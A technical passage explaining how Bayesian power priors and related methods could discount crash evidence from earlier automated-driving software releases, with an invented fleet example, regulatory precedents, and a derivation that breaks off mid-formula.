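# Discounting crash evidence from earlier automated driving releases with power, commensurate and meta-analytic-predictive priors

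## Why might miles driven by an earlier release count for less?

An automated driving system is software that steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle. Developers replace this software often, and each version they deploy to a fleet is a release. A common measure of a fleet's safety is its crash rate, the number of crashes of a given severity per million miles. Serious crashes are rare, so estimating their rate precisely takes many millions of miles. By the time a fleet has driven that far, it has driven most of those miles on releases it no longer uses. In September, Waymo (2026), a driverless taxi company, published safety results covering 270 million miles and many releases.

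The newest release is hard to judge because it has driven few miles itself, and the many older miles come from different software. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they want to use patient data from past trials in a new one, and they have developed ways to give the older data less than full weight. The power prior, the commensurate prior and the meta-analytic-predictive prior are among the best known. No published work appears to apply any of them to releases of driving software, so the calculations below are illustrative and use an invented fleet.

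### When the software or its use changes

A crash rate estimated from past miles describes the new release only if nothing relevant has changed since. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) give the general condition that the probability of failure must be the same in the period that supplied the data and the period the safety claim covers. A change to the system, or to where or how it operates, can break this condition.

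A small change to the code can cause a large change in how a car drives. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a December filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo describes a release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Earlier releases already had a feature that moved the car along when it was holding up a bus or another priority vehicle. After the change, the software sometimes classed a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations by the time a hotfix (a repair sent out between ordinary releases) had reached all of them in mid-November. The case is good evidence that behaviour can shift between releases. However, no collisions resulted, so a crash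 count would have missed the fault, and the case doesn't show that the crash rate changed.

The effects of retraining a neural network are even harder to predict, because training adjusts numbers throughout the network and the developer cannot list in advance which manoeuvres will change. Retraining can also happen often. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which needs a human driver to watch the road, reached version 14.3.1 on 14 April 2026. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.7* (2026), a page from a service that tracks Tesla software, upgraded training led to improvements in "a wide variety of driving scenarios". Version 14.3.4 followed on 15 June, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), and 14.3.8 on 26 August, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026). By 24 October Tesla was rolling out 14.3.13, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD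 V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026). That is twelve steps in 193 days, or one about every 16 days if every number in the sequence reached customers. The notes give little indication of which steps mattered, because those for April, June and August open with the same items and the October notes were identical to the previous version's.

Where a fleet drives also changes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May 2026, updated its driverless fleet between 16 and 29 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Freeways and city streets have different crash rates per mile, so the fleet's overall rate could have changed in those weeks for reasons unrelated to how well any release drives.

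Old miles are still informative about whatever has stayed the same between releases, which presumably includes much of the code and most of the hardware. Waymo dated the software with the construction-zone fault from March 2022 to May 2026, which suggests that the fault persisted through many releases.

### A model for crash counts

In a hypothetical fleet, the old software drove 50 million miles and had 40 crashes at or above a fixed severity, such as airbag deployment. The new release has driven 5 million miles with 4 such crashes. The benchmark is the rate for human drivers on the same roads, 1.2 such crashes per million miles, and the developer wants to claim that the new release has a lower rate. The old and new software have both had 0.8 crashes per million miles, so this is a favorable case for combining their data.

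Write λ for the true crash rate per million miles. The usual model for the number of crashes x in m million miles is the Poisson distribution:

P(x | λ, m) = (λm)^x · e^(−λm) / x!

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, use the Poisson model for road testing, following an annex to ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of driving functions. They state that the model assumes the expected count is proportional to the distance driven, at a constant rate; two events practically never coincide; and one event does not alter the probability of another. A software change could change the rate. Independence is also doubtful, because a whole fleet runs the same software. Waymo told NHTSA that seven of its vehicles entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. If crashes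 cluster in that way, the Poisson model makes an estimate look more precise than it is.

With the observed x held fixed, the same formula becomes a function of λ called the likelihood, which measures how well each possible rate accounts for the crashes. A Bayesian analysis multiplies the likelihood by a prior, a probability distribution for λ that represents what the analyst knew before the new data came in. The product, rescaled so that the total probability is one, is the posterior, which represents what the analyst knows afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) defines these terms the same way.

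For crash counts the convenient prior is a gamma distribution. Gamma(a, b) has a density proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ), and its mean is a/b. The likelihood is proportional to λ^x · e^(−mλ), so multiplying the two just adds the exponents:

Gamma(a, b) prior, then x crashes in m million miles → Gamma(a + x, b + m) posterior

Each crash adds one to *a* and each million miles adds one to *b*, so a gamma prior acts like an earlier record of *a* crashes in *b* million miles. The example starts from Gamma(0.5, 0), equivalent to half a crash in zero miles. This is the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for adding almost no outside information. Its density does not integrate to one, but this is harmless here because the posterior density does once the fleet has driven any distance.

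With the new miles alone, the posterior is Gamma(4.5, 5). Its 95% upper bound, the rate below which 95% of the posterior probability lies, is about 1.69 crashes per million miles. In this example, the developer may claim to beat the benchmark only if that bound is under 1.2. The developer therefore can't make the claim, even though the observed rate is a third below the benchmark. The posterior probability that the true rate is under 1.2 is only 79%.

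### Counting every old mile, or none

The simplest fix is to pool all 55 million miles as if one release had driven them. The posterior becomes Gamma(44.5, 55), the upper bound drops to about 1.02, and the developer can make the claim.

The developer could have made that claim almost regardless of how the new release performed. Suppose the new release had had 12 crashes in its 5 million miles instead of 4. That is 2.4 per million, twice the benchmark, and on the new miles alone the probability that the release is worse than the benchmark would be about 99%. Yet the pooled bound would be 1.18, so the release would still pass. The FDA draft similarly warns that, without a discount, data from adults would often overwhelm the data from a trial in children, whatever that trial's results.

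Starting again from zero avoids this but requires many more miles. With 5 million miles of its own, a release can support the claim only if it has two crashes or fewer. A release with a true rate of 0.8 crashes per million miles has about a 24% chance of that. If its crashes kept occurring at that rate, it would need nearly 19 million miles before the bound fell below 1.2, and a fleet that changes software every few weeks may never drive that far on one release. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues add that when the earlier system has operated for many years, new testing is very expensive yet provides much less evidence. Developers do not rely on crash counts alone. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), for instance, describes a wider readiness review that the company repeats before safety-relevant updates.

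### Partial borrowing and historical controls

Medical statisticians faced the same choice with historical controls. A randomised trial compares patients on a new treatment with a control group on a placebo or standard care. If earlier trials had similar control groups, data from those patients could replace some of the data from new control patients. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, credit the statistician Stuart Pocock with popularising the idea in a 1976 paper.

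*Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* (Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues, 2026) lists Pocock's six conditions for using an old control group: the old and new groups should have the same treatment, eligibility rules, method of evaluation and patient characteristics, the same organisation and investigators should have run both studies, and there should be no other reason to expect different results. Hatswell and colleagues point out that real data only occasionally meet these conditions exactly. One reason is drift, a gradual difference between old and current data that can arise, for example, because general medical care improves.

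Most of the list carries over to driving. The same method of evaluation corresponds to the same definition and reporting of crashes, and the same patient characteristics correspond to the same mix of roads, weather and hours. The requirement for the same treatment fits less well, because an old software release is an earlier version of the treatment. Statisticians have concentrated on borrowing controls because the control treatment stays much the same from one trial to the next, while the treatment under test tends to change. Borrowing across releases therefore applies these methods to the treated side of the comparison, where medicine has used them least. Of the 37 mid-stage trials that Weru and colleagues reviewed, 21 borrowed for the control arm alone, and only four borrowed information on the treated patients or the treatment effect from outside the trial. One precedent is the main trial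 of Rebyota, a product against recurrent *C. difficile* infection that the FDA approved in 2022, which formally incorporated data from an earlier trial. However, both trials tested the same product, whereas a new release is by definition different software.

Partial borrowing means that old miles inform the estimate at less than full weight. The clearest way to express the weight is in effective miles, the number of new-release miles that would provide as much information as the discounted old record. Clinical statisticians use effective sample size in the same way, with patients in place of miles. For a gamma prior, b is the effective miles, in millions, and a is the effective crashes. For more complicated priors, different methods of calculating effective miles can give different answers, so an analyst should say which one they used. The table shows how the example changes when the old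 record shrinks but keeps its rate of 0.8.

| Old evidence counted | Posterior for λ | 95% upper bound | Safer than 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gamma(4.5, 5) | 1.69 | No claim |
| 10 million effective miles, 8 effective crashes | Gamma(12.5, 15) | 1.26 | No claim |
| 20 million effective miles, 16 effective crashes | Gamma(20.5, 25) | 1.14 | Claim |
| All 50 million miles, 40 crashes | Gamma(44.5, 55) | 1.02 | Claim |

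The result changes at about 14 million effective miles, so whether the developer can make the claim depends on whether an old mile counts for more or less than a little over a quarter of a new one. We can't determine that from the arithmetic so far.

An analyst can fix the discount before seeing the new release's crashes, which is static borrowing, or adjust it according to how well the old and new data agree, which is dynamic borrowing. The basic power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a chosen power between 0 and 1, is static. Commensurate priors and mixtures of an informative prior with a vague one are dynamic. The FDA draft describes static methods as easier to design and dynamic methods as better protection against prior-data conflict, where the new data (12 crashes in 5 million miles, for example) would be surprising if the prior were right. Dynamic methods also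 have more settings to choose, such as how fast borrowing should decrease as the data diverge. Among the trials reviewed by Weru and colleagues that borrowed from outside sources, fixed discounts were the most common choice, but only four of the 12 trials that used one explained where the number came from.

*From priors to performance* (2026), a review of all these methods, describes the aim as controlled borrowing, in which the outside data improve the inference without dominating it. Borrowing carries some risk under any setting. *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data* notes that a clinical trial analysis that gains power from outside data cannot also strictly control its false positives. Here, a false positive would mean declaring a release safer than the benchmark when it is not.

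The old miles also need not all get the same discount. Suppose the 50 million miles came from five successive releases of 10 million each, with 12, 9, 8, 6 and 5 crashes, oldest first. The rate falls from 1.2 to 0.5 crashes per million miles. The new release's rate of 0.8 equals the average of the five but is higher than either of the last two. It is unclear whether the fall is real. If all five releases had the same true rate, their counts would vary at least this much about 44% of the time, although the corresponding figure from a test for a steady trend is about 6%. An analyst who believes in the trend will want to give the oldest miles very little weight, and may also wonder whether the new release is worse than the one before it. That is uncertain too, because a release with a true rate of 0.5 would have four or more crashes in 5 million miles about a quarter of the time.

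## How is evidence from earlier versions treated today?

Crash statistics for automated fleets usually give full weight to miles driven on earlier releases, while the statistical methods engineers use to argue that a changed system is safe often give those miles none. A few researchers have tried to give them partial weight, but with methods quite different from the three priors.

### Pooled crash records

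Waymo is the only company that has published enough data for a rigorous analysis of its crash rate, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo. By March 2026 its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.30 airbag-deployment crashes per million miles, compared with 1.68 for human drivers in the same areas. Most of its safety studies pool all the driverless miles to date, because splitting them by release would reduce statistical power. The peer-reviewed papers behind its methods also each use a single cumulative total, first 7.1 million miles and later 56.7 million. The company says researchers who study automatic emergency braking also combine data from different software versions, and even different manufacturers.

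Small parts of a crash record can be uninformative. According to Webull, an investment platform, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in four cities. Waymo's crash rate was lower in three of them and 4% higher in Austin, but the lead researcher, Eric Teoh, said the Austin sample was too small for a firm conclusion. Dividing the same miles by software release would have produced many samples with the same problem.

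Pooling suits Waymo's question of how its service as a whole compares with human driving, but it shows much less about the newest release. Waymo had passed 270 million miles by the end of June, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million in three months, a little under a fifth of the total. If the airbag crash rate had doubled in those months, the pooled rate would have risen only from 0.30 to about 0.36, still 79% below the human benchmark.

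A fleet this large, which drives about 550,000 miles a day, may not need old miles for every purpose. Suppose every car ran the same new release and, as with the invented fleet, the 95% upper bound had to fall below the benchmark. For airbag crashes, 3.3 million miles with no more than two crashes would be enough. The fleet would drive that far in six days, and a release with a true rate of 0.30 per million miles would have a 92% chance of meeting the requirement. For crashes with serious injuries, where the benchmark is 0.23 per million miles, the release would need about 8.4 million miles without one, or 15 days. For deaths, Scanlon and colleagues put the US rate at 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024, and meeting that benchmark would take about 160 million miles without a death, or nearly ten months. Old miles are therefore most useful for the rarest outcomes, and for developers with smaller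 fleets or a smaller safety advantage over human drivers.

Testing only whether a release beats human drivers can also miss a serious step backwards if its predecessor was far safer than they are. A release with twice Waymo's usual airbag crash rate would still pass after 3.3 million miles about 68% of the time. That result would be correct, since its rate of 0.60 crashes per million miles is well below the human rate of 1.68, but the developer wouldn't learn that the rate had doubled.

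Scanlon and colleagues discuss several alternatives to an all-time total. An analyst can study one version alone, which gives the most precise answer if that version drives far enough. Some versions never do, and it is not obvious how large a change makes a new version. A rolling window keeps only the most recent miles, whichever releases drove them. They also mention a proposal in a 2018 report by the research organisation RAND to use the whole record but give recent miles more weight. This seems to be the closest the literature on driving crashes comes to discounting, though they give no formula for the weights. They recommend choosing the window before doing any analysis, because an analyst who can try several may settle on the most flattering one, and the same advice applies to choosing a discount.

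Waymo judges the safety of a new release separately from its overall record, through a readiness review whose acceptance criteria cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. Scanlon and colleagues cite a 2025 Waymo paper on approval guidelines for this step. Waymo describes the crash data as retrospective validation, a check on those decisions after the fact. It does not explain on its safety page how much the crashes of earlier releases count towards approving the next one. Outside researchers can't easily work this out, because the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA do not include mileage, and Waymo's downloads divide its miles by location but not by release.

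### Standards and reliability tests

Safety standards encourage developers to use operating experience but give little guidance on how much of it still counts after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) cites three standards: UL 4600 for autonomous products, IEC 61508 for safety-related electronic systems in general, and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. The last two include "proven in use" arguments, in which a good service record counts as evidence of safety. According to the paper, none of the three specifies how strongly a belief that the changed system is no worse should affect the new safety claim. In practice, developers often take an "all-or-nothing" approach, either reusing the old evidence in full or discarding it. The usual statistical methods favour discarding it because they require an unchanged probability of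 failure, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues noted.

ISO 21448, the standard behind the Poisson model in the previous section, is more permissive and lets developers reduce the required test driving by using "knowledge from prior vehicle programmes". However, Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for turning such knowledge into a prior, and warn that even small software changes can alter behaviour enough to make the knowledge unrepresentative. Until a method exists, they recommend a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, which for crash counts is Gamma(1, 0). This is slightly stricter than the Jeffreys prior. In the invented fleet, using the new miles alone, it raises the upper bound from 1.69 to 1.83 and lowers the probability that the release beats the benchmark from 79% to 71%.

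In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) built a prior from earlier driving and gave the old data full weight, which is equivalent to a power prior with exponent 1. They studied disengagements, which are much more common than crashes and occur when the automated system detects a failure and a human test driver has to take over. They started with a nearly flat prior, updated it with California's disengagement reports from December 2017 to November 2019 (mainly Waymo's), and used the posterior as the prior for a future test.

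In one test plan from Zheng and colleagues, the vehicles drive for 1,302 vehicle-days at about 210 miles a day and pass if they have 21 disengagements or fewer. Zheng and colleagues calculate that a system that passes has an 8.6% probability of being unacceptable, which they define as having 0.016 or more disengagements per vehicle-day. Yet a system exactly at that limit would average 20.8 disengagements over the test and pass about 57% of the time. Passing the test therefore provides little reassurance on its own, and the 8.6% depends heavily on the 2017–2019 data. If the software under test differs much from the software used then, the risk that a passing system is unacceptable could be far higher.

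Zheng and colleagues also have a version in which the disengagement rate follows a smooth curve as the developer improves the system. This is more realistic for a product under development, and it avoids treating the oldest data as a direct measure of current performance. But every old disengagement still counts in full when they fit the curve, and a smooth curve cannot represent a release that suddenly raises the rate.

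### Conservative Bayesian inference

No published work appears to apply the three borrowing priors to driving releases, and the main alternative in the literature is conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, and analysts often pick a convenient one that implies more than they know. In the conservative method, the assessor makes only a few statements they can defend, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate is below some level. The method then finds the prior consistent with those statements that gives the least confidence in the safety claim, and the assessor reports that confidence.

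Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to fatal accidents, using a rate for human drivers of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that an automated vehicle is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The vehicle must then drive 69 million miles without a death before the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. A classical test, which doesn't use prior confidence, requires 275 million miles. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence would need 476 million.

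Suppose the developer replaces the software after those 69 million miles. The assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old, and the method gives the number of miles the new version must drive without a death to support the same claim.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |
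| Old version ignored, new one assessed afresh | About 69 million |

At 80% confidence, using the old record more than doubles the driving required. This seems absurd, since a clean record and a probable improvement both seem favorable.

The worst-case prior explains this result. Here it contains three possibilities. It gives a 70% probability that both versions are 100 times safer than human drivers, 10% that both fall just short of human safety, and 20% that the old version is almost perfect but the new one falls just short. After 69 million clean miles on the old version, the case where both fall short has lost about half its weight. The case where only the new version falls short has lost none, because an almost perfect old version would be expected to produce a clean record. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, the assessor is then only 74% confident that the new version is safe enough,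 whereas an assessor who started afresh would begin at 90%. Once the old record is long enough, further clean miles on the old version make matters worse.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the two assessors start from different beliefs. The one who starts afresh is 90% confident that the new version meets the engineering goal. The other instead holds the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old. The result is therefore not a general argument against using old miles, but it does show that "probably no worse" is a weaker statement than it sounds, because it does not specify when the new version would be worse.

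In 2022 Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues closed that gap with an assumption they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must believe, with probability φ, that the new version is no worse whatever the old version's true failure rate is. The doubt can no longer collect around an almost perfect old version, and in their worked comparison confidence in the new version rises steadily with the old version's clean record. It rises only so far, however. As the old record grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence approaches

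φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n]

where n is the number of clean miles on the new version, p is the failure rate in the safety claim, and ε is the lower rate that the developer was aiming for. Before the new version has driven at all, n is zero and the expression equals φ. An unlimited supply of clean old miles therefore can't guarantee more confidence than the assessor already had in the change itself.

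With the 2020 figures, a φ of 99% would make new testing unnecessary, but a φ of 80% would still require about 144 million miles, twice as many as starting from scratch. The authors concentrate on cases where the assessor is more confident in the improvement than in the system meeting its goal, which are where the method helps.

It is doubtful that a software release qualifies. The paper's clearest example is an independent safety monitor added to an existing system, so that the new version can fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed. Retraining a neural network doesn't guarantee this, and neither did the Waymo update behind the school-bus recall. The paper also notes that a developer may change a vehicle to improve its performance, but that this may not make it safer.

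The most recent example, from August 2026, avoids the software problem by keeping the software fixed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao consider a vehicle that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving. On that basis they set the confidence that summer is no worse at 90%, though getting from those percentages to 90% takes judgement. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding 1,000 clean winter ones raises the guaranteed confidence in the safety claim from 84.4% to 89.9%. The winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so each is worth about an eighth of a summer one. A developer couldn't reuse that ratio as a constant, because the benefit of old evidence levels off here too. The authors leave software updates and other system changes for future work.

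Conservative inference requires the assessor to state a confidence in the change, which is not estimated from the old and new records. In return, it guarantees that no prior consistent with the assessor's statements would give a less favourable answer. The three borrowing priors lack this guarantee but easily handle records that contain crashes. The two-version conservative results described here cover only records without failures, so they cannot be applied as they stand to the invented fleet, with its 40 crashes on the old version and 4 on the new. Worst-case reasoning also requires many more miles once failures occur. For a single version with 43 deaths on its record, Zhao and colleagues calculate that supporting a claim to be 20% safer than human drivers would take about 79 billion miles, against 5 billion for a classical test.

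### Medical devices and military vehicles

Medical devices, like driving software, reach users in a series of versions. The FDA's 2010 guidance on Bayesian statistics in device trials allows data on earlier generations of a device to inform the trial of a new one, particularly when the changes are minor. The FDA's reasoning is that most devices act physically and locally, so the effects of a small change are often predictable. This is another precedent for borrowing on the treated side of a comparison, but the reasoning applies less well to driving software, where the effects of a small change are harder to predict.

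The US military tests a new vehicle in several phases, and developers often fix faults between them. Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman report in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models* that the National Academies advised the Defense Department in 1998, 2004 and 2015 to use data from all the phases. But nearly every published analysis of a major weapon system used only the last phase, typically because its vehicles were closest to the final design. Developers of automated driving systems also have to choose between using only the most relevant data and using a larger set that includes older versions.

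Fronczyk and colleagues tried the National Academies' approach on the Stryker, a family of armoured vehicles. They had data from a developmental test, run under controlled conditions, and from a shorter operational test that was closer to combat use. They gave each vehicle type its own failure rate and assumed that these rates came from a common distribution. They also estimated a single factor from the data to represent the drop in reliability between the two tests.

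The benefit of combining the two test phases was clearest where the operational test had produced few failures. The commander's vehicle failed only once in that test, which gave an estimate of 8,494 miles between failures, although none of the six vehicles tested had driven more than 2,000 miles. The estimate from the developmental test was below 2,200 miles. Combining the phases gave a more believable estimate. It also made it possible to produce an estimate for the medical evacuation vehicle, which had no failures in the operational test.

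The Stryker study is encouraging for borrowing across releases, with two reservations. The army had made no major changes to the vehicles between the tests, so the factor measured a change in conditions more than a change in design. Several types of vehicle also went through the same transition, which gave the model repeated observations of it, whereas a fleet's move to a new release provides only one observation of that change.

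The Defense Department's testing office, DOT&E, has since put the principle of discounting into its guidance. *Bayesian Methods* tells planners to consider the relevance of earlier data when weighting it, and to avoid priors so strong that new results can hardly change them. Full pooling in the invented fleet would break the second rule, since the release would pass even with 12 crashes in 5 million miles. The guidance also asks analysts to check how much their conclusions depend on the prior, but it doesn't provide a formula for the weight.

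A second example from Fronczyk and colleagues more closely resembles a series of software releases. They imagined four vehicles in three test phases, with repairs between phases, and tracked 26 kinds of failure separately. The model estimated the fraction of failures that each repair removed. The combined analysis found that all four vehicles became more reliable, whereas separate analyses of each phase found improvement in only two. But the model assumed that a repair could not increase the failure rate. Fronczyk and colleagues acknowledge that they built the improvement into the model, and that other analysts need not. A model of driving releases with the same assumption could not detect a release that was worse than the one before.

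## How does a power prior discount old miles, and which discount is best?

The power prior is the simplest of the three methods. Its only setting is the discount parameter a0, which runs from 0 (ignore the old miles) to 1 (count them in full). Ibrahim and Chen proposed it in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (2000) as a general way to use data from earlier studies. One of their motivating examples has the same difficulty as a crash record, because the events are rare and the count is small. If four of 50 animals exposed to a chemical develop a tumour and none of 50 unexposed animals do, the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The difference becomes much more convincing if many past experiments show that unexposed animals almost never develop that tumour.

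### The formula for crash counts

Ibrahim and Chen define the power prior as

π(λ | D0, a0) ∝ L(λ | D0)^a0 · π0(λ)

Here D0 is the old data, L(λ | D0) is its likelihood, and π0 is the initial prior, which describes what the analyst knew before seeing the old data. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". With a0 = 1 the formula is an ordinary Bayesian update on the old data, and with a0 = 0 only the initial prior remains.

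Suppose earlier releases had y0 crashes in m0 million miles. As a function of λ, their Poisson likelihood is proportional to λ^y0 · e^(−m0·λ). Raising this to the power a0 multiplies both exponents by a0:

[λ^y0 · e^(−m0·λ)]^a0 = λ^(a0·y0) · e^(−a0·m0·λ)

The initial prior is again Gamma(0.5, 0), so the power prior is Gamma(0.5 + a0·y0, a0·m0). The new release's y crashes in m million miles then count at full weight, and the posterior is

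Gamma(0.5 + a0·y0 + y, a0·m0 + m)

Each old mile counts as a0 of a new mile, and each old crash as a0 of a new crash, so m0 old miles add a0·m0 effective miles. In the invented fleet, with 40 crashes in 50 million old miles and 4 in 5 million new ones, the posterior is Gamma(4.5 + 40·a0, 5 + 50·a0). The last column of the table gives the largest number of crashes the new release could have had in its 5 million miles and still passed.

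| a0 | Effective miles | Posterior for λ | 95% upper bound | Safer than 1.2? | Most crashes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Gamma(4.5, 5) | 1.69 | No claim | 2 |
| 0.2 | 10 million | Gamma(12.5, 15) | 1.26 | No claim | 3 |
| 0.5 | 25 million | Gamma(24.5, 30) | 1.11 | Claim | 6 |
| 1 | 50 million | Gamma(44.5, 55) | 1.02 | Claim | 12 |

A power prior multiplies old crashes and old miles by the same factor, a0, so the old rate stays at 0.8 crashes per million miles whatever the discount, and only the confidence in it changes. From the old record alone, the 90% interval is about 0.61 to 1.03 at a0 = 1 and 0.43 to 1.38 at a0 = 0.2. An analyst therefore can't use a power prior to account for a suspicion that the new release is worse than the old ones. That would require a model that also shifts the rate. The FDA draft mentions using an assumed bias parameter when there is reliable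 evidence of the size of the bias or reason to suspect one.

Even a small a0 can leave the old miles with a lot of influence. Here, a discount of 0.1 leaves 5 million effective miles, as many as the new release has driven, so the old and new records influence the estimated rate equally. At 0.5, the old record has five times the influence of the new one. It therefore helps to report the effective miles next to the new miles, much as the FDA draft suggests comparing a prior's effective sample size with the size of the planned trial.

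### The tipping point

The conclusion changes at about 14 million effective miles, or an a0 of about 0.275. Statisticians call this the tipping point. Ohigashi and Sugasawa (2025), in *Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research*, define it as the first setting, in a list ordered beforehand, at which the result meets the criterion for success. They recomputed a complicated survival model at 91 settings, which took 202 minutes by the standard method and one minute by reweighting a single set of results. For crash counts, the gamma formula gives the answer immediately.

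Tipping-point analysis has become common when companies submit borrowed data to regulators, according to *NP-LEAP* (2026), a paper on a newer borrowing method. ICH, the international council that harmonises requirements for medicines, describes one use in its 2024 guideline on applying adult data to children. If the children's results look substantially better than the adults' but the children's trial was too small to succeed alone, the analysis shows how much weight the adult data would need for the conclusion to become positive. The invented fleet is a slightly weaker case because the new release's record only matches the old release's.

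A tipping point can show that a conclusion depends on almost complete borrowing. In one analysis, *NP-LEAP* varied the share of old patients assumed comparable with the new ones, in steps of 0.1. The 95% interval for the difference in 12-month survival excluded zero only when the share was 0.9 or 1, so the result is inconclusive for anyone who thinks a fifth of the old patients were different.

In a similar medical example, Ibrahim and Chen analysed a trial of the HIV drug zidovudine in 183 patients with inherited clotting disorders, using an earlier trial with 823 patients as the old data. They gave a0 a probability distribution instead of a fixed value, and tried five distributions. The 95% interval for the drug's effect included zero when the average weight on the old trial was between 0.02 and 0.26, and excluded zero only when the average weight was 0.53. Ibrahim and Chen advise against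 relying on one choice of settings. *The Power Prior*, their 2015 review of the method with colleagues, recommends several analyses, including one with a0 = 0 and one with a0 = 1.

For a driving release, the developer only needs to defend a range of discounts that lies above the tipping point, not an exact value. If engineers would accept any discount from 0.4 to 0.8, the claim is fairly robust. If their range is 0.1 to 0.5, the developer should not make the claim on this evidence.

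The tipping point depends on the new release's crash count. It would be about 0.16 with three crashes instead of four, 0.37 with five, and 0.46 with six. Each extra crash raises the weight the old miles need by roughly 0.1. Because the number of such rare crashes depends largely on chance, the tipping point of 0.275 is quite uncertain. This is another reason to settle the range of acceptable discounts before the release goes out.

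### When the new release does badly

Suppose 9 crashes had occurred in the new release's 5 million miles, a rate of 1.8 per million. Based on the new miles alone, the probability that the release is worse than the benchmark would be about 89%. The result would also conflict with the old record, because nine or more crashes would have only about a 3% chance if the fully weighted old record described the new release correctly.

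Full pooling would still give an upper bound of about 1.12, and the developer could claim that the release beats the benchmark. The calculated probability that it is worse would drop from 89% to 1.5%. A fixed a0 adds the same number of old crashes and miles even when the new release's data conflict with the old data.

A smaller a0 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. At a0 = 0.5, a release with nine crashes would have a bound of 1.30 and fail, but one with six crashes, an observed rate equal to the benchmark, would pass. At a0 = 0.2, a release could have at most three crashes and still pass, only one more than with no borrowing. In this example, any fixed a0 above about 0.71 would pass a release with nine crashes, even though its own crash rate is 50% worse than the benchmark.

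The usual remedy is to estimate a0 from the data, but this creates other difficulties. A fixed a0 is transparent. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, the analyst knows exactly how much old data has entered the analysis and can work out in advance how the choice affects the chance of errors. A safety reviewer could look at the last column of the table before the release drove any miles and object that six crashes is too many.

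If the old and new releases have the same rate, discounting is unnecessary, and any a0 strictly between 0 and 1 makes the posterior interval wider than it needs to be. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true value more than 95% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues prove this for normal linear models and show that it holds approximately, with enough data, for a wider class that includes Poisson counts. This error is tolerable for a safety claim because it makes the claim harder to establish.

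### A separate exponent for each release

Ibrahim and Chen extend the power prior to several old studies by giving each its own exponent and multiplying the results. If past release k had y0k crashes in m0k million miles and has exponent a0k, the posterior for the new release is

Gamma(0.5 + Σ a0k·y0k + y, Σ a0k·m0k + m)

where Σ means a sum over all past releases. When every exponent is the same, this reduces to the earlier formula. When they differ, the old rate is no longer fixed at 0.8, because releases with larger exponents pull the estimate towards their own rates.

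The effect can be large. The five past releases in the invented fleet each drove 10 million miles and had 12, 9, 8, 6 and 5 crashes, oldest first. An analyst could obtain 10 million effective miles from them in several ways:

| Exponents | Effective crashes | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the newest of the five, 0 for the rest | 5 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 for each | 8 | 1.26 |
| 1 for the oldest, 0 for the rest | 12 | 1.58 |

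The effective miles and the new release's record are the same in all three cases, but only the first set of exponents supports the claim. Effective miles are therefore an incomplete summary when the exponents differ, and an analyst should report the effective crashes too. Separate exponents also give a developer more ways to reach a favourable answer. There may be good reasons to give the newest miles more weight, and exponents that fall with age are an obvious way to do so, but they need a justification other than the upper bound they produce.

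### A compromise between ignoring and pooling

Raising a likelihood to a power may look arbitrary. In 2003 Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha gave it a justification based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions g and p it is

KL(g ‖ p) = ∫ g(λ) · ln[g(λ) / p(λ)] dλ

The divergence is zero when g and p are identical and grows as g puts more probability where p puts little. It is not symmetric, so KL(g ‖ p) generally differs from KL(p ‖ g). It is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used.

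Write p0 for the posterior that ignores the old miles and p1 for the posterior that pools them. An analyst who wants a distribution g close to both could minimise a weighted sum of the two divergences:

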